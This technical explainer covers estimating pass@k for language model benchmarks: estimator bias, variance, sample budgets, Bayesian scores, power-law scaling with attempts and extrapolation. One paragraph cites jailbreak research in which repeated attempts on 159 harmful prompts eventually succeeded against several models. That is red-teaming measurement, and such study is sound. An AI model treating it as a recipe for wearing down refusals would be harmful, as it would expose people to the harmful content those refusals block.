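The observed rate c/n is an unbiased estimate of p, but putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a score that is too low on average. The formula is concave in p, so overestimating p raises the score by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. Jensen's inequality also explains the earlier error in the opposite direction, where putting a benchmark's average p into the formula made the score too high because the averaging came before the formula instead of after it.

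Chen and colleagues interpret the plug-in estimate as the chance of at least one success when k samples are drawn with replacement from the pool of n, so the same failed sample can be drawn more than once. Ten draws from a pool of 20 contain only about eight different samples on average. The plug-in estimate of pass@10 is therefore close to pass@8. In the example, pass@8 would be 57.0%, and the plug-in estimate averages 56.8%.

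The bias shrinks slowly as n grows. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the plug-in estimate averages 56.8% at n = 20, 61.7% at n = 50 and 64.3% at n = 200. Two laboratories could test the same model, one with 20 samples and the other with 200, and report scores that differ by more than 7 points on average. Chen and colleagues warned of this bias, and simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm that the plug-in estimate is biased and the Codex estimator is not.

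### Computing it

The binomial coefficients get large quickly. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, and C(10,000, 5,000) has about 3,000, far beyond the roughly 308 digits that ordinary floating-point numbers can hold. Most of the factors in the ratio cancel, however, and leave a product of only c terms:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) · (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) · … · (1 − k/n)

For n = 20, c = 2 and k = 10, this is (1 − 10/19) · (1 − 10/20) = 0.237, and one minus that is 76.3%, as before. In Python:

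```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    if k > n:
        raise ValueError("pass@k needs at least k samples")
    all_fail = 1.0
    for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
        all_fail *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - all_fail
```

If n − c is less than k, there are too few failures to fill a subset of size k, so every subset contains a success and the estimate is 100%. The product formula needs no special rule for this case, because one of its factors is 1 − k/k = 0.

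The check on the first line is more important than it looks. Hugging Face's *code eval*, a widely available implementation, has an inner function that returns 1 whenever n − c is below k. This is correct when k is at most n, but for a problem with five samples, all wrong, and k = 10, it returns 100%. Anyone who copies only the inner function risks this error, because the surrounding code prevents it by reporting pass@k only if every problem has at least k samples. OpenAI's *human eval*, the original code for HumanEval, also skips values of k above n.

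### How noisy the estimate is

With the Codex estimator, the noise for one problem depends on p, n and k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, derive the variance (the square of the standard deviation) at the two ends of the range:

- at k = 1, it is p(1 − p)/n
- at k = n, it is (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n)

At k = n there is only one subset, so the Codex estimator is the same as the k-sample method and can only be 0 or 1. For values in between, Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance as a sum over r, the number of samples that two subsets of size k have in common:

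Σ [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], for r from 1 to k

The first bracket is the chance that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly r samples, and the second is the resulting covariance. When k is close to n, the subsets overlap heavily, so averaging over them removes little noise. *MaP* (2025) uses a simpler approximation of the variance for large n, the delta method, which gives k²p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)/n. This approximation is less reliable when n is small. In the example with 20 samples, it gives a standard deviation of 26.0 points, while the exact value is 29.3.

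The hardest of the three HumanEval problems from earlier, with p = 0.005, shows how the noise grows with k. With 200 samples, as in the Codex evaluation, the exact values are:

| k | True pass@k | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 39.4% | 32.3 points |
| 200 | 63.3% | 48.2 points |

All four estimates come from a single number, c. Kazdan and colleagues prove that, for a problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at the others. A pass@k curve therefore looks smooth even when it is based on few samples, and its points should not count as separate measurements.

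### How many samples to draw

A common rule is to draw two to four times as many samples as k. *QuestA* uses at least 2k. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, recommend 2k to 4k on the basis of a worst-case calculation. For each benchmark they assumed that every problem had the success probability that makes the estimate noisiest, and worked out the 95% margin of error for n = 2k (32 samples, k = 16) and n = 4k (128 samples, k = 32). The table adds the same calculation for n = k, and for n = 2k on AIME, which they left out:

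| Benchmark | Problems | n = k | n = 2k | n = 4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 974 | ±3.1 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | ±4.4 | ±2.9 | ±1.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±7.7 | ±5.0 | ±3.4 |
| AIME (one year) | 30 | ±17.9 | ±11.7 | ±7.9 |

Going from k to 2k samples cuts the margin by about 35%. Each later doubling cuts it by roughly 30%, as doubling the data does for any average. The margin doesn't drop unusually fast between 2k and 4k, so the rule is a compromise between precision and the number of samples. It works well for benchmarks with hundreds of problems. On AIME, 4k samples still leave a margin of more than two problems in either direction, and reducing it to ±3 points in the worst case would take more than 25 times k samples.

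Real margins are usually smaller than these, because the worst case for n = 4k requires every problem to have a true pass@k of about 41%. Problems that the model almost always solves within k attempts, or can never solve, add almost no noise. A small pilot is a better basis for choosing n than a fixed multiple of k, because the observed success rates can be put into the variance formula to find the n needed to detect the difference that matters for the evaluation.

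This plan has a weak point, which is problems with no successes at all. If c is 0, the estimated p is 0 and so is the estimated standard deviation, and Milletarì and Kundu caution that this does not show that p is really zero. The data rule out surprisingly little. With no successes in n samples, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a result would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The upper limit on pass@k is then

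1 − 0.05^(k/n)

A problem with no successes in 200 samples gets an estimated pass@100 of 0% with an apparent error of zero, but its true pass@100 could be anywhere from 0% to 78%. When the number of samples is ten times k, the upper limit is still 26%. Scores at large k depend most on hard problems, so an evaluator who studies large k should report how many problems had no successes.

### Noise from the choice of problems

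More attempts make the score on these particular problems more precise. They don't show how the model would do on other problems of the same kind. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two in a hierarchical model, in which the evaluator first draws N problems at random from a large population and then draws n attempts at each. For pass@1, the variance of the benchmark average is

τ²/N + (average of p(1 − p)) / (nN)

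where τ² is the variance of the success probabilities across the population. The second term is noise from the attempts and falls as n grows. The first is noise from the choice of problems, and n does not appear in it.

In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 48.3%, with a standard error (the standard deviation of the average) of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 outcomes as independent tasks would wrongly give a standard error of 2.5 points. Random variation between attempts at the same task contributed 2.0 points on its own, so unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would only have reduced the total from 7.3 to 7.1. Doubling the number of tasks would have reduced it to about 5.2.

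The formula's first term depends only on the number of problems, and its second only on the total number of samples, nN. For a fixed total, the best way to estimate pass@1 on problems of this kind is therefore to test as many problems as possible with one attempt each. The same split into two terms applies to pass@k, with each problem's pass@k in place of p, but every problem then needs at least k samples, which limits how many problems a fixed total can cover.

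The right error bar depends on the claim. If the claim is "The model scores 60% on these 500 problems", the error bar should include only the attempt noise, which is all that the margins from Fang and colleagues cover. It should also include the noise from sampling problems if the claim is "The model solves 60% of problems like these". This second claim assumes that the benchmark is a random draw from some population, which is doubtful when its makers picked the problems by hand. Running more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative selection.

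Comparing two models on the same problems is easier, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both and much of the problem noise cancels. In the booking tasks of Thinkingbox, Milletarì and Kundu measured pass rates of 53.4% before reinforcement learning and 62.7% after it, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the two scores were independent, the 9.3-point gap would have a standard error of 4.8 points and fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. Taking the difference task by task gave a standard error of 1.1 points, which puts the improvement beyond reasonable doubt. Publishing results for each problem lets others make this comparison.

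### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose giving up pass@k for ranking models. Their method, Bayes@N, starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what one believes about p before seeing any data. With the default, uniform prior, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The results then turn the prior into a posterior, an updated distribution for p. After c successes in n attempts, the mean of the posterior is

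m = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

and a model's score is the average of m over the N problems. The variance of the score is the sum of m(1 − m)/(n + 3) over the problems, divided by N². To compare two models, one divides the difference between their scores by the square root of the sum of their variances. If the result is 1.645, the probability that the higher-scoring model really is better on this benchmark is 95%.

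If all models have the same number of attempts, this method ranks them exactly as average accuracy does, because the score is a fixed linear function of average accuracy. The method adds a measure of uncertainty that works for small samples and does not drop to zero when a model fails every time. In one simulation with 30 problems, two artificial models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. The method ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time after 80 attempts per problem, and about 95% of the time after 199. Many published leaderboards rank models with gaps of this size using far fewer attempts.

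Hariri and colleagues also tested real models on four sets of competition maths problems, with 80 attempts per problem. On the HMMT 2025 problems, the ranking of 11 models by Bayes@N settled after 44.2 attempts on average, compared with 69.5 for the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025 the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. These results are weaker evidence against pass@k than they look, because the reference ranking was Bayes@N itself after all 80 attempts, which is the same as the ranking by pass@1. If one model is better at pass@8 and another at pass@1, this test counts a ranking by pass@8 as wrong even when it orders the models correctly by pass@8. The experiment shows that pass@1 needs fewer attempts than pass@k to produce a pass@1 ranking, but it gives no reason to drop pass@k when the intended use allows k attempts.

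They also claim that pass@k has no closed-form variance, but this no longer holds because Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for it. Like the margins from Fang and colleagues, the uncertainty in Bayes@N reflects variation between attempts but not the choice of problems.

Scorio, the code library that accompanies the method, includes a Bayesian pass@k based on the same approach. Its documentation gives an example with two questions and five attempts at each, where three attempts at one question and four at the other were correct. The Codex estimator gives a pass@2 of 95%, while the Bayesian version gives 83.9%, with a 95% credible interval (a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior) from 64.9% to 100%.

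When k is large, the uniform prior can badly overestimate pass@k. For a problem with no successes, the Bayesian estimate is k/(n + k + 1). With 200 samples and k = 100, that is 33%, so a model that failed every attempt on every problem would still get a pass@100 of 33%. With many problems, the interval around this figure would also be narrow. This happens because the uniform prior treats a p below 0.01 as very unlikely, though such values are common on hard benchmarks. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, instead estimate the prior from the results on all the tasks together. If most tasks turn out to be very hard, this prior gives more weight to low values of p.

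### What happens when one takes the logarithm

To fit a scaling law to −log(pass@k), an evaluator has to take the logarithm of an estimate, which brings the bias back. Write μ for the true pass@k of the benchmark and σ² for the variance of its unbiased estimate. Near μ,

−log(x) ≈ −log(μ) − (x − μ)/μ + (x − μ)²/(2μ²)

The middle term averages to zero because the estimate is unbiased. The last term averages to σ²/(2μ²), the variance divided by twice the squared mean. The estimated −log(pass@k) is therefore too high by about this amount on average, which makes the model look worse than it is. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the same effect in an unrelated problem.

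For a strong model, the bias is negligible. With a pass@k of 50% and a standard error of 3 points, it is 0.0018, compared with a −log(pass@k) of 0.69. With a pass@k of 2% and a standard error of 0.6 points, it is 0.045, which is like reading the 2% as 1.9%. The bias depends on the relative error, so it is largest for the weakest models. In a scaling law, these are the small, low-compute models at the start of the curve. The bias makes them look worse than they are but barely affects the large models, so the fitted curve is too steep and exaggerates the benefit of more compute.

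The approximation fails for very weak models, because the estimate may be zero and −log(0) is infinite. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, a small model solves each with p = 0.001, and the evaluator draws ten samples per problem. The true −log(pass@1) is 6.91, but in 37% of such evaluations none of the 1,000 samples is correct, so the evaluator cannot plot the point. A higher k does not help, since the Codex estimator gives zero at every k when there are no successes.

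Leaving out the infinite points reverses the bias. Only the luckier evaluations remain, and their average −log(pass@1) is 6.56, which makes the model look better than it is and the curve too flat. The most direct remedy is to draw more samples from the weakest models, which is usually affordable because small models are cheap to run. Where the estimate is never close to zero, one can also subtract σ²/(2μ²), using the estimated values of σ and μ. A third option is to fit the scaling law to the counts of correct and incorrect samples, without taking logarithms of the estimates. A result of 0 out of 1,000 can then be used like any other observation, as evidence that p is small.

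## How the score rises as attempts are added

With many samples per problem, an evaluator can plot pass@k against k. Most later work on this curve builds on an experiment by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, fifty times as many as the Codex evaluation, and found that a two-parameter formula often describes the rise well.

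### The experiment with 10,000 attempts

The experiment covered five benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems with a known final answer, MiniF2F-MATH asks for formal proofs that a computer can check, CodeContests consists of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 real software issues. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a whole session of an agent, Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts. On each of the others they took between 128 and 140 problems and drew 10,000 independent samples for each. Some of their results:

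| Model | Benchmark | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (k = 1) | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (k = 1) | 57% (k = 10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (k = 100) | 98.4% (k = 10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (k = 1) | 56% (k = 250) |

With 250 attempts and a reliable test suite, a weaker model beat the best system at the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt. Extra attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. But when a vote or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) selected Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the best result only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

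More attempts did not always help. No model in Pythia, a family of research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Lucky guesses could have inflated scores at such a large k, so Brown and colleagues read 105 of the accepted GSM8K solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fifteen of them came from problems that the model solved in at most 10% of its attempts. The reasoning was correct in eleven of these and incorrect in one, and the other three came from a problem with a wrong answer key. The rare successes on this benchmark therefore mostly came from correct reasoning, though fifteen solutions are a small sample.

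The team published all its samples, and several later analyses of the curve reuse them instead of running new experiments. Much of the evidence for the curve's shape therefore comes from the same few models and 128 MATH problems.

### The fitted curve

Brown and colleagues modelled the logarithm of coverage as a power of k. In the notation that later papers use, the formula is

−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

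or, equivalently, pass@k ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b)). The parameter a is the value of −log(pass@k) at one attempt, and b determines how fast it falls. The formula fitted most of the curves closely. The clearest exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, and the team considered the fits less exact than scaling laws for training.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, list the fitted values for the Pythia models on MATH. The last three columns here follow from the formula:

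| Model | a | b | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8.03 | 0.19 | 0.03% | 3.7% | 26% |
| Pythia-160M | 6.59 | 0.28 | 0.14% | 16% | 61% |
| Pythia-12B | 4.11 | 0.37 | 1.6% | 47% | 87% |

For Pythia-160M, the measured scores were 0.27% at one attempt and 57% at 10,000. The fit is too low by a factor of two at one attempt and 4 percentage points too high at 10,000, which is good for a two-parameter fit across four orders of magnitude in attempts.

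Brown and colleagues also noticed that the curves of models from one family look alike, apart from a sideways shift, when k is on a logarithmic axis. If the shift were the only difference, a larger model would need the same fraction of a smaller model's attempts to reach any given score, and b would be the same for both. But the fitted b nearly doubles from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. Levi's *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) models mathematically how training changes this slope.

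### Why a power law is surprising

On a single problem, each further attempt multiplies the chance of failure by 1 − p. With p = 0.1, ten more attempts always cut that chance by 65%. A power law falls far more slowly. With b = 0.35, cutting −log(pass@k) by 55% takes ten times as many attempts, whether from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues asked how an average of exponential curves could turn into a power law. They first plotted the curve for each MATH problem separately and found that it fell exponentially. This result was almost guaranteed, because the Codex estimator they used gives a nearly exponential curve for any problem as long as k is far below n. The better reason to expect an exponential is that every sample was an independent draw from the same model.

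How the score rises with more attempts depends on how difficulty is distributed across problems. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 10% on each of three benchmarks. On one, every problem has the same probability of success per attempt, p = 0.1. On the other two, p follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters. The smaller the first parameter, the more problems have a p close to zero.

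For Beta(1, 9), the density is 9(1 − p)^8. About 37% of the problems have a p below 0.05, and 4% have a p above 0.3. The average chance that all k attempts fail is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k · 9(1 − p)^8 dp = 9 / (9 + k)

Beta(0.35, 3.15) has the same mean but many more nearly impossible problems, and its exponent is close to those of real models.

| Attempts (k) | Every p = 0.1 | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(0.35, 3.15) |
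|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 41% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 92% | 72% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99.1% | 87% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 94% |

In the two Beta benchmarks, the easier problems are solved within a few attempts. Harder ones take more, and however large k is, some problems are still unsolved after k attempts. Each problem's chance of failure falls exponentially with k, but the average falls more and more slowly because the harder problems account for a growing share of it.

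### Deriving the power law

Suppose that near zero the density of success probabilities behaves like C · p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. The average failure at large k then follows in four steps, by the change of variable that *More Bang for the Buck* uses:

1. The average failure is ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k P(p) dp. For large k, only problems with a p of about 1/k or less contribute much. At k = 1,000, for example, a problem with p = 0.01 stays unsolved only 0.004% of the time.
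2. For such small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and C · p^(b−1) can replace P(p).
3. Substituting z = kp gives C · k^(−b) · ∫₀^∞ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz.
4. The remaining integral does not depend on k. It is the gamma function Γ(b), which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(1) = 1 and Γ(0.35) ≈ 2.55.

So for large k,

1 − pass@k ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

When failure is rare, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, so both follow the same power law. For Beta(1, 9), C is 9 and b is 1, so the estimated failure rate is 9/k. At k = 100 the estimate is 9.0% and the exact value is 8.3%. At k = 10 the estimate is too inaccurate to be useful, at 90% compared with an exact value of 47%.

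Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also proved the converse. If −log(pass@k) follows a power law with exponent b at large k, the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1), provided the density is reasonably smooth there and no problem is strictly impossible.

The exponent therefore measures how quickly problems become rarer as they get harder. If b = 1, a benchmark has ten times fewer problems with p below 0.001 than with p below 0.01, but if b = 0.35, it has only 2.2 times fewer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that halving the failure rate therefore takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. That is twice as many for b = 1 and about seven times as many for b = 0.35.

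Newer models show similar exponents. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, fitted b = 0.39 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO lowered b to 0.34, so halving the failure rate would take 7.7 times as many attempts instead of 5.9. The training helped most on problems that the model could already solve some of the time. Two methods that give harder problems more weight kept b at 0.37 and 0.39. If both power laws continue to hold, a model that beats its base model at k = 1 but has a smaller b will eventually fall behind it as k increases. This is one way the reversals after reinforcement learning could arise.

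### When the power law fails

A power law needs problems with success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. If the smallest p on a benchmark is some positive number m, the average failure can never exceed (1 − m)^k, and it falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues worked out several cases:

| Success probabilities | Average failure at large k |
|---|---|
| All equal to p | (1 − p)^k |
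| Uniform between m > 0 and some maximum | proportional to (1 − m)^k / k |
| Uniform between 0 and some maximum | proportional to 1/k |
| Beta(α, β) | proportional to k^(−α) |
| Any continuous density with a positive value at zero | proportional to 1/k |

They found a real example in data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Hughes and colleagues had collected the data by making up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful prompts. For models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, −log of the average success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts, with exponents between 0.26 and 0.49 for text prompts. For Llama 3 8B, this quantity fell faster than any power law. Every prompt worked on that model within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the decline. The exponents for the other models are less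 certain than those for MATH, because this experiment stopped sampling a prompt once an attempt succeeded.

Problems that the model can never solve (p = 0) cause the opposite failure. The curve flattens below 100%, and the formula needs an irreducible error term. This happened to Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K, where one problem asks for a gambler's average loss over three races. The correct answer is $3.50, but the answer key has $3 because of an arithmetic error. The model never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts, so its score stopped at 127 of 128 problems. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct did answer $3 in some of its attempts and got credit for the problem.

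Even with the right difficulty distribution, k may be too small for the power law to hold. For Beta(1, 9) the true exponent is 1, but the slope of −log(pass@k) gives an exponent of 0.55 between 1 and 10 attempts, 0.87 between 10 and 100, and 0.98 between 100 and 1,000. Decugis and colleagues call their fitted b an "effective slope" because it matches the true exponent only in the limit of large k.

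The derivation assumes that failure is rare, so it does not explain why the formula fits the Pythia models' curves at low scores. These models still fail on a large share of MATH after 10,000 attempts. *DecompRL* (2026) gives an interpretation that covers the whole curve. It treats a problem as solved once k exceeds 1/p, the average number of attempts until the first success. The fitted formula then implies that log(1/p) follows a Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest of several random quantities. Each problem might be difficult in several respects, with the worst of them determining how hard it is. The distribution is centred at k = a^(1/b), where the formula gives a score of 37%. This is 46 attempts for Pythia-12B and about 46,000 for Pythia-70M.

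A new benchmark may not have the distribution that produces a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues suggest that power laws are common partly because benchmark makers aim for problems that range in difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns.

### Levi's model

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already connected the curve to varied difficulty, starting from a simple picture of memory. A model has memorised the answers to a fraction A of the problems but does not always retrieve them correctly. It always fails on the rest. For the memorised problems, the chance of failure on one attempt follows a Beta(α, β) distribution. Averaging over the problems gives

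pass@k = A · [1 − Γ(α + β) · Γ(k + α) / (Γ(α) · Γ(k + α + β))]

Levi's distribution describes failures, so its parameters are in the reverse order. The Beta(1, 9) benchmark above has α = 9, β = 1 and A = 1, and the formula again gives a failure rate of 9/(9 + k). At large k, the failure rate on the memorised problems falls as k^(−β), so β corresponds to b.

Levi fitted the formula to the MATH curves that Brown and colleagues had measured for Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-2.8B. The fitted β was between 0.32 and 0.38, and A was between 0.93 and 1.

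Levi assumes a particular distribution from the start and so gets a formula for every k, including small ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues assume much less and show that only the density near zero matters, but their result holds only at large k. Levi's model also allows for impossible problems through a ceiling, A, so A − pass@k falls as a power law instead of 1 − pass@k. The ceiling is hard to measure in practice. A value of 0.93 means that about nine of the 128 problems are impossible, but nine problems with a p of one in a million would look the same after 10,000 attempts.

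Levi also tried an alternative in which all problems are equally hard and the attempts are correlated, so each new attempt adds less than the last. The i-th attempt counts as i^(−κ) of an independent attempt, for some constant κ. With κ = 0.8, one of the fitted values, 100 attempts count as about 8 independent ones, and 10,000 count as about 27. This version also fits the curves well. Correlation and varied difficulty have similar effects on the average, and *When More Sampling Hurts* proves that correlation lowers coverage below 1 − (1 − p)^k.

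The results for individual problems can distinguish the two explanations, which the average curve alone cannot do. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded in more than 75% of its attempts on 84 of the 128 problems and in at most 10% on five. Because the samples were drawn independently, such differences can only come from the problems. Levi presents the correlated version as an effective description, and varied difficulty is the better explanation for these data.

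### The hardest problems and small benchmarks

On the Beta(1, 9) benchmark, about 9% of the problems have a p below 0.01. These problems account for about a tenth of all failures at one attempt, but two thirds at 100 attempts. If a fault in the tests made all of them impossible, pass@1 would fall from 10% to 9.96%, too small a change for an evaluator to notice. Pass@100 would fall from 92% to 89%, and pass@10,000 from 99.9% to 91%.

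A small benchmark contains few such problems, so chance decides much of its score at large k. If someone drew 30 problems, the number in one year's AIME, from the Beta(1, 9) distribution, an average of 2.5 would remain unsolved after 100 attempts, but the number could easily be one or four. −log(pass@100) is 0.034 with one unsolved problem and 0.143 with four. In about 7% of cases, no problem would remain unsolved and −log(pass@100) would be zero, which cannot appear on a logarithmic axis.

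The published results depend on similarly small numbers of problems. The 98.4% that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached on MATH is 126 of 128 problems. Solving one more would have raised the score by less than a percentage point but halved −log(pass@k), from 0.016 to 0.008. Gemma-2B's 7.1% on CodeContests is ten problems out of 140.

The power law must also end at some number of attempts on any finite benchmark. In a set of 100 problems drawn from Beta(1, 9), the hardest has a p of 1/901 on average. Beyond a few thousand attempts, little is left to solve and the failure rate falls exponentially. With Beta(0.35, 3.15), which is closer to real models, the power law continues for many more attempts. A set of 128 problems would contain, on average, one with a p below about one in four million, and ten thousand attempts at that problem would almost never include a success.

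Drawing more samples per problem reveals more of this hard tail, while adding problems makes its measured size less dependent on chance, so neither can replace the other. Singh and Singh show that n samples per problem determine only the first n moments of the difficulty distribution (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ). Fitting a distribution to predict the score at a larger k therefore requires an assumption about problems that the model has hardly ever solved.

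## Predicting the score at more attempts than were sampled

An evaluator may want pass@1000 but have money for only 16 samples per problem. On a benchmark of 500 problems, that is 8,000 samples, while a direct estimate of pass@1000 needs at least 500,000. The evaluator therefore has to predict the scores for more than 16 attempts.

Problems that the model has not yet solved make the score hard to predict. A problem with p = 0.01 yields no success in 16 attempts 85% of the time, and a problem with p = 0.0001 yields none 99.8% of the time, so both usually appear in the data as 0 out of 16. Yet with 1,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly solve the easier problem and would have only a 9.5% chance of solving the harder one.

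Refining the Codex estimator cannot remove this difficulty. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* derives the limit from a theorem Kolmogorov published in 1950, by which a function of p can be estimated without bias from n attempts only if it is a polynomial in p of degree n or less. Since 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k, an unbiased estimate needs at least k attempts. Any prediction for more than n attempts therefore depends on an assumption about the problems.

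### Extending a straight line

The simplest approach is to estimate pass@k for every k up to n, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues attribute this method to Brown and colleagues, among others, but the formula they print is a different one. It makes the logarithm of pass@k itself a straight line in log(k), so that

pass@k ≈ C · k^s

for some constants C and s. Brown and colleagues fitted −log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b), where the straight line appears only after taking the logarithm a second time. The Beta(0.35, 3.15) benchmark from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose the evaluator knows its pass@1 and pass@16 exactly and draws each line through these two points:

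| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 10% | 48% | 87% |
| C · k^s | 10% | 48% | 509% |
| exp(−a · k^(−b)) | 10% | 48% | 88% |

Kazdan and colleagues report that the regression often predicted pass rates above 1, which they lowered to 1 before computing its error. The formula of Brown and colleagues cannot predict a pass rate above 1, because a and k^(−b) are both positive, which makes the exponent negative and the result less than 1. The comparison therefore shows that C · k^s extrapolates badly, but not how well Brown and colleagues' formula would have predicted the same data.

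Their other objections apply to both formulas. Every point comes from the same counts, and the noise differs greatly between small and large k. Ordinary regression assumes instead that the points are independent and equally noisy, and it gives each k the same weight.

Extrapolation can also fail because the early part of a curve may follow a different power law from the later part. Suppose the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. For small k the first term dominates, and a power law through the values at k = 1 and k = 16 predicts a failure rate of 0.2% at k = 1,000. The true rate is 1.3%, almost six times as high, because nearly all of it comes from the second term, which falls more slowly. More precise estimates at small k would not help much, since the power law already looks like a good fit there.

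### Fitting the difficulties instead

Another approach is to estimate the difficulty distribution and then compute pass@k from it for any k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* sorts the problems into logarithmically spaced bins by their observed success rate and fits a Beta distribution to the number of problems in each bin. Many problems have an observed rate of exactly zero, where the Beta density can be infinite or zero, and binning avoids evaluating the density there. The distribution also has a third parameter, the highest possible success probability, which the method sets slightly above the highest observed rate.

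That work used the fit to estimate the slope of the curve from up to 10,000 attempts per problem. When Kazdan and colleagues used the same fit to extrapolate from far fewer samples, it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. In a test on 10,000 artificial problems with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 samples per problem, the fitted distribution put too much weight on nearly impossible problems.

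They blame the widths of the bins. A simpler cause, when there are few samples, is that the method also treats the observed success rate as the true rate. A problem with p = 0.05 has a 44% chance of yielding no success in 16 attempts, and the method then puts it in the lowest bin with problems that are almost impossible.

### The beta-binomial method

The replacement that Kazdan and colleagues propose skips the observed rates and works with the counts. It has four steps:

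1. Assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, with α and β unknown.
2. Work out how probable each count is under that assumption. The probability of c successes in n attempts, averaged over all possible values of p, is C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β). Here B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). This is the beta-binomial distribution.
3. Multiply these probabilities over all the problems, and choose the α and β that make the product as large as possible.
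4. Compute the forecast from the fitted values: pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

A count of zero now causes no difficulty, because the formula gives it an ordinary probability. For example, in a benchmark of 100 problems with 16 samples each, 52 problems might have no successes and 16 might have exactly one. Beta(0.35, 3.15) predicts these counts. Beta(1, 9) has the same pass@1 of 10%, but it predicts 36 and 24, so it makes the observed counts much less probable. Beta(1, 9) forecasts a pass@1000 of 99%, while Beta(0.35, 3.15) forecasts 87%.

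The budget of attempts can be divided unevenly between problems by giving each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. Ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts, and any remaining ties are broken at random. Easy problems soon have a success, after which new attempts go to the problems that still have none, so hard problems get most of the budget.

Under such a rule, the Codex estimator would be biased, as in the earlier example of stopping at the first success. The beta-binomial fit avoids this particular bias because the rule chooses the next problem from past results alone. The rule therefore multiplies the probability of the data by a factor that does not involve α or β, so their best-fitting values stay the same.

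To justify favouring hard problems, Kazdan and colleagues work out the best allocation for a simpler estimator, the plug-in estimate, supposing that one already knew every p. With many samples, the number of attempts at a problem should be proportional to

√(p · (1 − p)^(2k−1))

For k = 1,000 this is largest at p = 0.0005, and a problem with p = 0.01 should get about 3,000 times fewer attempts than one with p = 0.0005. A problem with p = 0 should get none. The practical rule cannot identify such a problem, so if the benchmark contains one, the rule will spend the whole remaining budget on it and any other problems without a success. The extra failures can still be useful. In a simulation where half the problems had p = 0.3 and half were impossible, they helped the method correctly estimate that the curve levels off at 50%.

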